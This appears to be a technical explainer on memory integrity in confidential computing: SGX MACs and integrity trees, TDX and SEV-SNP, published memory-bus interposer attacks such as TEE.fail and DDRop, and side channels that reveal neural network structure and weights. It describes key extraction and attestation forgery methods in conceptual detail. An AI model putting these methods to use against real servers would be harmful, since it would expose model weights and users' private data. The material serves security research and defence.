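H_K is a checksum function whose key, K, stays on the chip. When the memory controller writes a line, it computes the MAC and stores it in DRAM too. When it reads the line back, it recomputes the MAC from the data it receives and compares it with the stored one. An attacker who changes the ciphertext cannot work out the matching MAC without the key. The MAC also covers the address, so an attacker cannot move a valid line and its MAC to another place in memory undetected.

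The integrity check needs a secret key. Mouha and Dworkin note that version 1.5 of SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, relied on an ordinary unkeyed checksum inside the encrypted data to detect changes, and that an attack got past it.

Intel built MACs into the first version of SGX, as Gueron (2016) explains in *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors*. The engine encrypted data in counter mode and computed a 56-bit MAC for each 64-byte line. To compute the MAC, it split the encrypted line into eight 64-bit numbers, multiplied each by its own secret number in a finite field, and XORed the products. It then XORed the result with a pad, made by encrypting the line's address and version number with AES, and kept 56 bits. Each MAC therefore took only one AES operation.

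An attacker can still guess a 56-bit MAC, but a random guess has only a 1 in 2^56 chance of being right, or about 1 in 72 quadrillion. The guessing has to happen on the machine itself, since only its engine can check the answer. After a mismatch, the SGX engine discarded the data before it reached the cache and locked the memory controller. The machine hung until someone restarted it, which changed the keys. Even at a thousand restarts a second, Gueron calculates, the first success would take about 2 million years on average. For one of its MAC standards, NIST asks for at least 64 bits in general and allows fewer only in specific applications. Locking the machine after one wrong guess is a good reason to accept 56 bits here.

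### Why an old value passes the check

A MAC shows that the controller once wrote this data to this address, but not that the data is the latest. Suppose a service stores part of one customer's KV cache in a line of memory, then later reuses the line for another customer's. The version number goes from 7 to 8, and the controller keeps both the version number and the MAC in DRAM. An attacker on the memory bus copies the data, version number and MAC after the first write and puts them back after the second.

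| Event | Data in DRAM | Version number in DRAM | MAC in DRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller writes A | Encrypted A | 7 | MAC of A with 7 |
| Controller overwrites it with B | Encrypted B | 8 | MAC of B with 8 |
| Attacker restores the copy | Encrypted A | 7 | MAC of A with 7 |

On the next read, the controller fetches version number 7, computes the MAC of the old ciphertext with 7 and finds that it matches. It then generates the pad for version 7 and decrypts A. The attacker did not need to know the key or the data.

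This could expose secrets as well as corrupt results. If the attacker is the second customer and restores enough of the first customer's cache, the model would continue the first customer's conversation, and the attacker could ask it to repeat the earlier text. Hua and colleagues conclude that the controller must also protect the version numbers. If the controller always had the correct current version number, 8, the old MAC would fail the check.

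### The integrity tree in the first SGX

The simplest protection would be to keep every version number on the chip, where the attacker cannot change it. That would take 7 bytes for every 64 bytes of protected data, far too much for on-chip memory. An integrity tree gives the same protection with a few kilobytes on the chip.

The SGX engine packed eight 56-bit version numbers into one 64-byte line, along with a 56-bit MAC that protected them. That MAC depended on a counter one level up the tree, which increased whenever the version line changed. Eight of these counters shared a line with their own MAC, which depended on a counter at the next level, and so on up to the root. By default, SGX set aside 128 megabytes (MB) of DRAM, of which 96 MB held data. Three levels of counters were in DRAM, and the root took up 4 kilobytes (KB) on the chip.

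To read a line of data, the engine checked this chain:

1. It took the on-chip counter for the 256 KB of data around the line. No attacker could have altered this counter.
2. It fetched the level 2 line for the same 256 KB and checked its MAC using the on-chip counter. A match proved that the line's eight counters were current.
3. It used one of those counters to check the level 1 line, which covered 32 KB of data.
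4. It used a level 1 counter to check the level 0 line, which covered 4 KB.
5. It used a level 0 counter to check the line of version numbers, which covered 512 bytes.
6. It used the version number to check the data's own MAC and to decrypt the data.

The engine calculated the locations of all the lines from the data's address, so it could fetch them in any order, but it released the data only after every check had passed. The read fetched six lines from DRAM instead of one: the data, a line of data MACs, the version line and one line from each of three levels of counters.

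The attack on the KV cache now fails. If the attacker restores the old data, MAC and version line, the version line's MAC no longer matches because its counter in level 0 has gone up. Restoring the old level 0 line as well moves the mismatch to level 1. The attacker can continue up the tree, but the last check uses a counter on the chip, which the attacker can't roll back.

For each write, the engine had to increase the version number and the counters above it, and recompute the MACs along the way. Before changing anything, it verified the old contents of each line. Otherwise, an attacker could have put back an old version number for a neighbouring line just before the update, and the engine would have computed a fresh, valid MAC over it. A counter that wrapped around would also have let old data through, but Gueron estimates that exhausting a 56-bit counter would take at least eight years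 of continuous writing.

The engine kept recently used version numbers and counters in a small cache and stopped climbing the tree at the first one it found there. Gueron tested a Go-playing program on ten inputs, all small enough to fit in the protected region, and measured slowdowns of 2.2% to 14%, with an average of 5.5%. The processor's ordinary caches served most of this program's memory accesses, which is unlikely for a network with gigabytes of weights.

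### The same tree over 128 GB

An AI server with 128 GB of memory to protect has 2^31 lines, or about 2.1 billion (counting 1 GB as 2^30 bytes). Storing a 7-byte MAC for each line takes 14 GB, and the version numbers take another 14 GB. The SGX layout fits eight MACs or eight version numbers into each 64-byte line, which raises both totals to 16 GB. Each level of the tree above the version numbers is one-eighth the size of the level below it.

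| Structure | First SGX, 96 MB of data | The same design, 128 GB of data |
|---|---|---|
| Data MACs | 12 MB | 16 GB |
| Version numbers | 12 MB | 16 GB |
| Level 0 counters | 1.5 MB | 2 GB |
| Level 1 | 192 KB | 256 MB |
| Level 2 | 24 KB | 32 MB |
| Level 3 | 4 KB, on the chip | 4 MB |
| Level 4 | – | 512 KB |
| Level 5 | – | 64 KB |
| Level 6 | – | 8 KB |
| Level 7 | – | 1 KB, on the chip |

The security metadata takes about 34.3 GB, or 27% of the size of the data it protects. On a machine with only 128 GB installed, about 101 GB remains for data. The other 27 GB could have held the KV cache of eight 10,000-token conversations with the 70-billion-weight model described earlier.

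A read that finds none of its metadata in a cache now fetches ten lines from DRAM: the data, its MAC line, its version line and seven levels of counters. The bus carries ten times as much data as for an unprotected read, but the wait can be less than ten times as long because the requests can overlap.

Reading weights in order adds much less traffic, since one metadata line covers several neighbouring data lines. With enough cache for all types of metadata, the extra traffic falls to about 27%, the same as the extra storage. But the SGX engine did not cache data MACs, so even at best it moved two lines for each line of data. With that engine, a 70 GB model that reads all its weights for each token would move at least 140 GB per token. Hua and colleagues simulated conventional protection, with a cache for verified MACs, on several networks and found that it increased memory traffic during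 inference by an average of 36.1%. Their own design avoids the tree by computing version numbers on the chip from the accelerator's schedule.

### Why server processors dropped the tree

Intel's engineers faced the same problem when they moved SGX from PCs to large servers. *Supporting Intel SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in 2021) explains that they could extend the protected memory by storing more counters on the chip or by adding levels to the tree. If the tree kept three levels in DRAM, as in the first SGX, on-chip storage would have to grow in proportion to the protected memory, from 4 MB of counters for 128 GB to 32 MB for 1 terabyte (TB). Each additional level multiplies the protected memory by eight but adds another fetch to a read that misses the caches. For 1 TB, the metadata would take up about 274 GB.

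Intel removed the tree and the MACs, and switched SGX on servers to the AES-XTS engine that already encrypted the rest of memory. According to Johnson and colleagues, this left only a small delay on each memory access. *TEE.fail*, a study of attacks on server TEEs by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes the change as a step back, made to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

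The tree had also stopped some software attacks, and Intel had to replace that protection. In a server's complicated memory layout, two addresses can point to the same place in DRAM (aliasing). Malicious software could use an unprotected alias to overwrite protected data. The old engine would have detected the change because the MACs and counters would not have matched.

The replacement uses one spare bit in each line's error-correction storage to record whether protected code wrote the line. If ordinary software reads a protected line, the hardware returns a fixed value instead of the ciphertext. If protected code reads a line that ordinary software wrote, the hardware treats this as an attack and disables SGX. The bit cannot reveal two aliases that both lie inside the protected region, so trusted firmware tests for those when the machine starts.

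Johnson and colleagues state that the new scheme stops software, but not someone with hardware access, from altering or replaying protected data. Intel kept integrity and replay protection on the link between processors in a multi-processor server, which uses counter mode encryption. A link is easier to protect than DRAM because the processor at each end can count the messages.

### What Intel TDX checks

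TDX, Intel's TEE for virtual machines, has two integrity modes, logical and cryptographic, and neither includes an integrity tree. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) reports that logical integrity is the default and presents an attack that exploits the missing freshness check.

Logical integrity relies on the ownership bit, which is 1 if the last write to the line used one of the key numbers reserved for TDX, and 0 otherwise. A protected virtual machine that reads a line marked 0 gets a fixed pattern and a poison signal, which marks the data as unusable. The hypervisor gets a fixed pattern if it reads a line marked 1. It can still overwrite the line, but that clears the bit, so the virtual machine's next read reveals the change.

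This mode does not check the data itself. If someone flips a ciphertext bit on the memory bus and leaves the ownership bit unchanged, the processor decrypts the block to noise and passes it on.

Cryptographic integrity adds a 28-bit MAC for each line (Intel's paper also gives the length as 29 bits). The MAC covers the ciphertext, the encrypted address, the ownership bit and the poison bit, and is computed with a secret key. The controller stores it in the error-correction space, so it takes up no extra memory or bandwidth, but error correction is weaker because fewer bits remain for it. A random guess succeeds once in about 268 million tries, so the MAC offers far less protection than the old engine's 56 bits. But a wrong guess returns poison instead of data, and an attacker who has to restart a virtual machine after each failure would still need a very long time.

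The MAC includes no version number. An attacker who records a line with its MAC and later restores both at the same address, under the same key, therefore passes the check. Intel's own assessment reflects this:

| Attack | First SGX | TDX, logical integrity | TDX, cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alters or replays data | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Someone with physical access alters data | Protected | Not protected | Partly protected |
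| Someone with physical access replays data | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |

The stronger mode also helps against Rowhammer, an attack in which software flips bits in DRAM by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. The MAC can detect these flips, which the ownership bit does not reveal.

### What AMD SEV-SNP relies on

AMD's SEV-SNP controls who can write to memory instead of storing MACs or building a tree. According to AMD's white paper, SEV-SNP guarantees that a virtual machine reading a private page either sees the value it last wrote or gets an error.

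The processor enforces this with the Reverse Map Table, which records the owner of each 4 KB page of DRAM. According to *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, each entry takes 16 bytes, so a table for 128 GB occupies 512 MB, or 0.4% of the memory, compared with 27% for the SGX layout. The processor checks the table after translating a program's address into a physical one, and caches the result to avoid repeating the check on every access. In measurements, SEV-SNP with encryption slowed a standard set of integer programs by about 4%, and a Java benchmark and a financial benchmark by 2%.

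Suppose a malicious hypervisor has saved an encrypted page of weights, and the customer has since loaded a new model over it. The hypervisor cannot copy the old page back, because the table lists the customer's virtual machine as the owner and the processor blocks the write. If the hypervisor instead puts a different physical page at the same address, the hardware marks that page as not validated, as it does every newly assigned page. Only the virtual machine can change that, with a special instruction. A virtual machine that validates each of its pages only once gets an error when it reads the substitute.

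These checks apply only to accesses that pass through the processor, so they can't detect changes made on the memory bus or in the DRAM chips. The encryption adds no MAC that could reveal such changes either. AMD considers these attacks out of scope because, according to its white paper, they are very complex and require considerable access and resources.

The table also has to be secure from the moment the processor sets it up. *RMPocalypse* describes a software attack that corrupts one entry during setup and then uses it to tamper with all the others. The attack worked every time and effectively disabled the ownership checks, so the attackers could switch a protected virtual machine into debug mode, bypass attestation and read its secrets.

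## Does the memory encryption in today's servers stop an attacker on the memory bus?

The encryption in current server processors stops an attacker who copies memory and leaves, but not one who stays on the memory bus of a running server and also controls its software. Between autumn 2025 and September 2026, two research groups published four attacks that used an interposer, and each attack broke a TEE from Intel, AMD or both.

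| Attack | Target | Effect on traffic | Cost of equipment | Missing guarantee | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025, DDR4) | Intel SGX | Observes | About $1,000 | Randomised encryption | The key that signs SGX attestations |
| Battering RAM (2025, DDR4) | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Alters | Under $50 | Integrity and freshness | Read and write access to SGX memory, forged SEV-SNP attestation |
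| TEE.fail (October 2025, DDR5) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Observes | Under $1,000 | Randomised encryption | An Intel attestation key, signing keys from an SEV-SNP virtual machine |
| DDRop (September 2026, DDR5) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Alters | $159 in parts | Freshness | A victim's memory and forged attestation on TDX |

### WireTap

WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, attacked SGX on third-generation Xeon servers. The researchers placed a probe between the processor and a DDR4 module and recorded the encrypted traffic at a reduced speed of 1,333 million transfers per second, according to *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing*, an explainer from the test-equipment maker Keysight.

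The probe reads traffic on the memory bus without altering it. The attack works because AES-XTS is deterministic, so under the same key, a value written to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. The researchers built a dictionary by making the processor write known values and recording the ciphertext of each. When one of those ciphertexts appeared again at the same address, they knew which value had been written.

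A dictionary helps an attacker only if the data has few possible values. A 16-byte block that always holds one of 16 known table entries has 16 possible ciphertexts at a given address, while a block of 16 random bytes has 2^128, far too many to list. The best target is therefore software that processes a secret in small pieces, as cryptographic software often does.

The researchers used their dictionary to recover the key that signs SGX's attestation statements. The quoting enclave, a program supplied by Intel, holds this key, and its working memory is in DRAM like any other program's. With the key, they could forge statements that look exactly like a genuine enclave's.

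Each server has its own signing key, so a leak exposes only one machine's identity. But a customer who receives a signed statement cannot tell whether the key that signed it has leaked. An attacker can therefore buy one suitable server, extract its key in private and use it to impersonate a protected machine to any customer who accepts genuine Intel hardware as enough proof. Keysight classes this as a "break once, run everywhere" attack.

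### Battering RAM

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built an interposer for less than 50 euros that changes the address reaching the memory module, so that two different addresses lead to the same place in DRAM. Because SGX tests for such aliases at start-up, the interposer passes traffic unchanged during the test and creates the alias afterwards.

The researchers could use the alias to capture ciphertext and put it back later. AES-XTS ties ciphertext to its address, but this does not stop an attacker from putting old ciphertext back at the same address. SGX on servers also encrypts all enclaves with one key. The researchers captured ciphertext from a victim's enclave and replayed it into their own, where the processor decrypted it. They could write to protected memory in a similar way.

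On SEV-SNP, where each virtual machine has its own key, the researchers instead attacked the launch digest, a checksum of the software a virtual machine starts with. The processor keeps this digest in encrypted memory during the launch. The researchers recorded the encrypted digest of a legitimate virtual machine and replayed it while a backdoored one was starting. According to Keysight, the Secure Processor then attested the backdoored machine as genuine.

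The same team published BadRAM in 2024, and Intel and AMD responded with software fixes. KU Leuven says Battering RAM cannot be fixed so easily because the weakness is in the hardware.

### TEE.fail

Neither DDR4 attack applied directly to TDX, which runs only on DDR5 servers. In October 2025, Chuang and colleagues, whose team included the WireTap researchers, extended this kind of attack to DDR5 with a passive interposer. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but they built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, including an outdated logic analyser (an instrument that records digital signals).

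Their probe monitors one memory channel, while Intel's servers need at least 16 for SGX and TDX. The researchers therefore changed the operating system to send the data they wanted through the monitored channel. A technician with a probe but no control over the software would have to wait for useful data to pass through that channel.

Their main target was the Provisioning Certification Key, from which all SGX and TDX attestation on a machine draws its authority. An Intel-signed enclave uses it to certify the keys that sign individual statements. Its signing method, ECDSA, needs a fresh secret number, k, for every signature. Slightly simplified, a signature contains two public numbers, r and s, where

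`s = (h + r × d) / k`

Here h is a checksum of the signed message and d is the private key, and all arithmetic is modulo a fixed public number. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can solve for the key:

`d = (s × k − h) / r`

To compute r, the software works through k a few bits at a time, using each group to select an entry from a table. If it takes four bits at a time, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit k requires 64 selections. Each selection moves one of 16 possible values through memory, and deterministic encryption turns these into 16 recognizable ciphertexts. An observer who matches all 64 selections to their table entries has the whole of k. The researchers extracted the key from one signing operation.

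The attack works even when such code runs in constant time, meaning that its duration does not depend on the secret, because the code still moves different data for different secrets. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on AMD's Zen 5 servers by recovering signing keys from the constant-time ECDSA code in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, inside an SEV-SNP virtual machine. The Ciphertext Hiding feature on these servers stops the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's encrypted memory, but it does not change what crosses the bus.

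The damage was greater on Intel servers because SGX and TDX keep their attestation keys in main memory, whereas on AMD servers the Secure Processor signs the attestations. The researchers extracted a key from a fully patched Intel machine that Intel's service rated "UpToDate". With that key, they could certify their own signing keys and produce valid SGX or TDX attestations for software running without any protection.

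Guarding the attestation key better would not be enough. The group also attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose participants all hold the same master key inside SGX enclaves. They read one participant's private key from the bus and used it to obtain the master key, without attacking the attestation system. Virtual machines often receive the decryption key for a model's weights through a similar key exchange, so the same approach could probably expose the weights too.

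### What a stolen attestation key does to GPU protection

NVIDIA's secure mode has its own attestation, in which the GPU signs a statement about itself. The statement proves that a genuine GPU in secure mode exists, but not that this GPU is doing the customer's work. For that, the customer relies on software in the protected virtual machine on the CPU, which they trust because of Intel's or AMD's attestation.

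Chuang and colleagues broke this chain at the CPU. They forged the TDX attestation with their stolen key and presented a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. They demonstrated this on a programming notebook host and a front end for a language model, both built with dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running software under TDX. Both applications passed NVIDIA's attestation while their workloads ran without any TEE protection.

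The interposer was not connected to the GPU or its HBM. A model's owner might consider HBM too hard to probe and require GPU attestation before releasing the key to the weights, but the owner would still be sending that key to an ordinary machine whose operator can read everything in memory. Users who send private text to such a service are exposed in the same way. Chuang and colleagues list training proprietary AI models and protecting encrypted chats among the current uses of TEEs.

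### DDRop

DDR5's redesigned command format blocks the address trick used by Battering RAM, but in September 2026 De Meulemeester and colleagues published another way to alter DDR5 traffic. Their interposer makes the memory module discard selected writes and stops the module's error report from reaching the processor. It works at the memory's full speed and costs $159 in parts when built in batches of ten. The attacker needs brief physical access once to install it and can then run the attack entirely from software.

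If an attacker drops a write, the old data stays in memory, still decrypts correctly and, without a freshness check, passes as current. Earlier replay attacks had to record ciphertext and put it back, but DDRop only has to block the update. This is particularly useful to an attacker when a program clears memory before reusing it.

On TDX, DDRop attacks the page tables that translate a virtual machine's addresses into physical addresses in DRAM. Trusted firmware manages these tables in encrypted memory so that the hypervisor cannot change them. When the firmware sets up a new table, it first fills the page with empty entries. DDRop drops those writes, so the page keeps its old contents, which the attacker had prepared to decrypt into valid table entries. This step works every time, and the attacker's own virtual machine can then reach any physical address in the server.

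The attacker's next step depends on TDX's integrity mode. In the default mode, logical integrity, the processor does not check the data with a MAC. The attacker can overwrite the structure that holds a victim's settings, including a flag that marks the machine as open to debugging. The victim's structure is encrypted with a different key, so the overwritten part decrypts to noise, and the debug flag has a 50% chance of becoming 1. If attempts are independent, five give a 97% chance of success. The hypervisor can then read the victim's memory as plaintext through the official debugging interface. Afterwards, the attacker restores the original ciphertext, and the victim continues to run with its attestation status unchanged.

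The optional cryptographic integrity mode gives each line a 28-bit MAC. Data written under the attacker's key would fail the check when the processor reads it under the victim's key, so this mode should prevent the debugging attack. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the researchers used only the default mode when they demonstrated the debugging attack and read a victim's memory.

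Cryptographic integrity does not stop the attacker from falsifying what their own virtual machine is running. That machine's settings are encrypted under its own key, so a change made from inside it carries a valid MAC. De Meulemeester and colleagues start a virtual machine with a backdoor and replace its launch measurement, Intel's equivalent of the launch digest, with that of a trusted workload. TDX then signs a valid statement containing the false measurement, so the attacker does not need to steal a signing key. A model's owner who checks the statement would hand the weights to the backdoored machine.

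SEV-SNP has the same gap in freshness, and De Meulemeester and colleagues report that DDRop can interfere with its virtual machines. But they claim forged attestation only for TDX, and SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the impact on AMD as more limited. This is probably because AMD's design has no equivalent of the encrypted page tables that the TDX attack corrupts. On AMD, the hypervisor keeps the page tables, and the processor checks each access against the Reverse Map Table. However, Battering RAM did forge attestation from the memory bus on AMD systems with DDR4.

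### Out of scope for the vendors

Intel and AMD do not dispute the results, but they say they never promised that their products would withstand such attacks. In its response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel wrote that its AES-XTS encryption gives limited confidentiality and "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities". It said it had published this limit in 2021, and it declined to issue a CVE, the standard identifier for a security flaw. Intel repeated its position after TEE.fail. AMD said it planned no mitigations for TEE.fail because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks, and both companies said the same about DDRop.

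In its review of TDX 1.5, Google described the technology as primarily a defence against a malicious or compromised host. Nearly everything it listed under that heading was software, such as the hypervisor and the start-up firmware.

The researchers answer that customers buy TEEs so that they don't have to trust the operator. Chuang and colleagues found that many applications use TEEs explicitly for this purpose. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the appeal of a TEE as separating the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it and the customer who controls the data. Some blockchain networks admit any machine with a valid attestation, regardless of location, so the owner may keep it at home with full physical access. De Meulemeester and colleagues say that a data-centre insider, a tampered delivery or a government order could each provide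 the brief physical access that DDRop needs.

Both positions can be correct, and which one matters depends on the customer. A company that rents servers from a large cloud provider, and trusts the provider's guards and staff, still gets protection against other tenants and hackers who take over the hypervisor. A company that sends its weights to an operator it doesn't trust gets much less protection than it probably expects. The vendors' argument was also stronger when bus attacks were expensive. According to Keysight, excluding them made sense when the equipment cost a million dollars, but not now that graduate students can build it on a small budget.

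### Randomised encryption and freshness

Chuang and colleagues call deterministic encryption one of the fundamental problems of server TEEs. If the ciphertext changed with every write, as it does in counter mode, an observer could not build a dictionary, and WireTap and TEE.fail would not work. Intel's first version of SGX, on PCs, encrypted memory this way. But Sakurai (2026) notes in *TEE Anchor* that Intel has discontinued SGX on PCs, partly for performance reasons. Sakurai also considers it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the encryption engine in existing processors through a microcode update, so servers already in data centres will keep their deterministic encryption.

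A design that randomises only some writes would still be vulnerable. The Counter-light scheme of Wang and colleagues, for example, falls back to encryption without version numbers when memory traffic is heavy. An attacker who controls the server's software could create heavy traffic and look for repeated ciphertexts.

Randomised encryption also does not stop DDRop or Battering RAM. If the version numbers are stored in DRAM without further protection, an attacker can make the processor read old version numbers along with old data. An integrity tree would detect both attacks because its top-level counters are on the chip, where an interposer cannot block their updates.

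Intel dropped the tree from its servers because it requires extra storage and memory traffic. An option with less overhead might be to use the tree only for the most sensitive structures, such as page tables and attestation keys. That would block the TDX attack described above but leave the customer's own data open to replay.

Intel has shown little sign of planning such a change. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reported that the company will concentrate on TDX and support existing SGX servers into the early 2030s. The article lists protected connections to devices, post-quantum cryptography and better attestation as planned additions to TDX, but mentions no new memory encryption. Software attacks are easier to repair. For example, AMD has issued firmware updates against Fabricked, a software-only attack on SEV-SNP disclosed in April 2026.

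To defend against Battering RAM, Intel recommends the cryptographic integrity mode, which is available on fifth-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores. Its MAC covers the address, so the processor can detect a line that an alias has moved. The mode is worth turning on for TDX servers because it also blocks DDRop's attack on other customers' virtual machines. It doesn't protect against a passive probe, since the encryption remains deterministic.

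### Looking for the interposer at start-up

Another defence is to have the server check its memory for an interposer each time it starts, since an attacker normally has to switch the machine off to fit one under a memory module. Slow interposers would be fairly easy to catch, because the firmware can measure the memory's speed and compare it with what the modules should support. WireTap and TEE.fail both ran the memory below its normal speed.

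Newer devices are much harder to detect. Battering RAM's interposer behaves like plain wiring until the attacker activates it, so it got past SGX's existing test for aliases. DDRop's interposer runs at full speed and can also stay idle until needed. A check would have to detect the extra board itself, perhaps from small differences in signal timing, or keep testing for dropped writes while the server runs. It would also need a trustworthy place to run. De Meulemeester and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the start-up firmware, which TEEs are supposed to tolerate. Such an attacker can make the firmware report that everything is normal. Detection would therefore make an attack harder without ruling it out.

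### Proof of location

One remedy that works on existing processors is to show the customer who physically controls the machine. Ordinary attestation proves that a genuine chip is running certain software, but not that the chip is in a guarded data centre. Every server processor with a TEE has a unique identifier that appears in its attestation or in the accompanying certificates. In Sakurai's TEE Anchor, the organisation that runs a server signs a certificate for that identifier. The customer checks the attestation as usual, then checks that the processor's identifier matches the one in the organisation's certificate.

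This would have defeated TEE.fail's attack on remote customers. The stolen key belongs to one particular chip, Intel's certificate for the key names that chip, and no reputable operator has signed for it. In Sakurai's tests, the additional check took about 5 milliseconds. Several other schemes have the same aim:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Where it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
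| AMD's VLEK | A cloud provider registered with AMD | SEV-SNP | Apparently not open to other organisations |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | SGX, TDX | Tied to Intel's own attestation software |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | A cloud provider, through a security chip in the server | Confidential virtual machines | 300 to 550 milliseconds per signature, and the security chip can have flaws of its own |
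| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations, by majority vote | Machines in a shared registry | Costly checks, such as visits by witnesses |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP, Arm's CCA | Only a prototype, tested on emulated hardware for CCA |

*Proof of Cloud* (2025), which is separate from the alliance of the same name, introduced Data Center Execution Assurance. Chuang and colleagues report that after they disclosed TEE.fail, several blockchain projects moved towards location checks or lists of approved chips.

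These schemes require customers to trust the operator's locks, staff and purchasing, even though customers use a TEE to avoid trusting the operator. An insider who installs DDRop in a certified server can still forge the launch measurement of a rogue virtual machine, because the chip's identifier is correct and the certificate is valid. So can an authority that compels the operator to cooperate. Sakurai excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines, and leaves the organisation to guard against supply-chain tampering. An attacker could also extract a server's key before selling the server to a reputable company, which would then certify a chip whose key had already leaked. Sakurai suggests that buyers reset such secrets when they put a machine into service, and Intel offers a factory reset for SGX that does this.

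## What can still be learned about a neural network whose memory is encrypted?

Memory encryption hides the contents of each line but not its address. A DRAM chip needs an address and a read or write command for each access, and the memory controller sends both unencrypted. Lee and colleagues point out that anyone who can probe the bus sees both, and the probe also records when each request occurs. Addresses, commands and timing remain visible even under counter-mode encryption with a full integrity tree.

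### Layers in the address trace

Suppose an accelerator runs a small convolutional network, a type commonly used for images. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across its input, and each filter produces one output map, or channel. This network has two convolutional layers and a final layer that scores ten classes. The accelerator stores each number in one byte, writes every layer's activations to DRAM, and keeps each kind of data in its own range of addresses, labelled A to G here. For one picture, a probe on the bus records the following traffic, in lines of 64 bytes:

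| Period | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 lines from A, 7 from E | 64 lines to B |
| 2 | 64 lines from B, 72 from F | 32 lines to C |
| 3 | 32 lines from C, 320 from G | 1 line to D |

The attacker finds the boundaries between periods by looking for reads of recently written addresses. The accelerator writes to B before reading from it, so the first read from B shows that layer 1 has finished. E, F and G must hold weights, because the accelerator reads them but never writes to them.

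The number of lines then limits what each layer can look like:

`weights = filter width² × input channels × output channels`

`activations = map width² × output channels`

The attacker submitted the picture and knows that it has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours. The weights fill seven lines, so they take up 385 to 448 bytes, and the output fills 64 lines, so it takes up 4,033 to 4,096 bytes. Only two designs fit these sizes if filters and maps are square and the maps are no wider than the picture. Layer 1 has either 16 filters of width 3 that produce 16 × 16 maps, or four filters of width 6 that produce 32 × 32 maps. Designers rarely use even widths, so the first is far more likely. The same reasoning gives 32 filters of width 3 for layer 2. The last layer has 20,480 weights for 2,048 inputs, so it has ten outputs.

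Some details remain unknown, such as whether layer 1 halves the picture by moving its filters two pixels at a time or by merging neighbouring results afterwards. The attacker can train a network of each kind and keep the most accurate one.

Hua, Zhang and Suh introduced this attack in 2018, according to *Mitigating Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* by Liu, Dachman-Soled and Srivastava. It narrowed AlexNet, an early image classifier, to 24 possible structures, according to *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (2023). Liu and colleagues repeated the attack in a simulator on four networks with four to eight layers, and narrowed each to between one and eight candidates.

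The 2018 attack also had a second stage that extracted weights. It works only if the attacker can choose inputs and the accelerator saves bandwidth by leaving out zeros when it writes activations, which *DNNCloak* (Che and Wang, 2022) describes as a common optimization. The amount of traffic then reveals how many activations are zero. The attacker submits an image that is black except for one pixel of value x. An output that depends on this pixel equals w × x + b, where w is a weight and b a constant called the bias, and the network replaces negative results with zero. The attacker varies x until the amount of traffic changes. This happens where w × x + b = 0, so w = −b / x. Repeating this with other pixels gives the filter's other weights as multiples of the same b.

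### DeepSniffer

On a GPU, sizes are harder to work out because caches absorb part of the traffic and the software library chooses between several programs for the same type of layer. *DeepSniffer* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2020) therefore records, for each program the GPU runs, the running time, the amounts of data read and written, the ratio of input to output, and how far back in the sequence its inputs were produced. A model of the kind used in speech recognition then converts these measurements into the most likely sequence of layers.

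The order of the layers helps identify them because designers follow conventions. When the researchers used only the measurements of each program on its own, they misidentified about 30% of the programs on average. They trained their model on randomly generated networks and tested it on well-known ones running on an NVIDIA K40. The error rate, which is the number of missing, extra and wrong layers divided by the true number of layers, was 4% for ResNet-34, 7% for ResNet-152 and 14% for NASNet, which has a more complicated layout.

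They then tested whether the recovered structure helps an attacker fool the network. The attacker trains substitute networks, finds tiny changes to an image that make the substitutes assign it to a chosen wrong class, and tries the altered image on the victim network. Against a ResNet-18, the attack succeeded in 14.6% to 25.5% of cases with substitutes from other network families or a mixture of them, and in 43% with other ResNets. With structures recovered from the trace, it succeeded in 75.9%, even though the layer sizes were not exact.

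Hu and colleagues used the GPU's performance counters instead of a bus probe, so their results show that the information would be enough, but not that anyone has captured it from the wires. They argue that addresses are easier to record than data on GDDR5, the graphics memory they studied, because the address signals run at a lower frequency. Neither addresses nor data are easy to reach on a GPU with HBM.

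### Accesses that depend on the user's input

According to *TENNOR* (2026), a computation is oblivious if its memory accesses depend only on public information, such as the length of the input. A conventional neural network is nearly oblivious if its structure is public, because it reads the same weights in the same order for every input. Newer work has looked for the parts of networks whose memory accesses vary with the input.

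Some networks skip calculations that matter little for a particular picture. *Guessing Outputs of Dynamically Pruned CNNs Using Memory Access Patterns* (Wu, Tiwari and colleagues, 2021) showed that an observer can infer the network's answer from the resulting differences in memory traffic. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) recovered weights and biases from networks running inside SGX, because the library code for some activation functions accessed memory differently depending on the value it was processing.

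Language models have a similar weakness before the first layer, in the tokenizer that splits the user's text into tokens. The tokenizer looks up pieces of the text in tables, so the entries it reads depend on what the user wrote. *OTRO* (2026) found that an attacker who sees which cache lines the tokenizer accesses can reconstruct a prompt exactly, even if the whole service runs in a TEE. This attacker controls the server's software and observes accesses through page faults or the processor's shared caches. Someone with only a bus probe would probably see less, because the processor serves many of these lookups from its caches.

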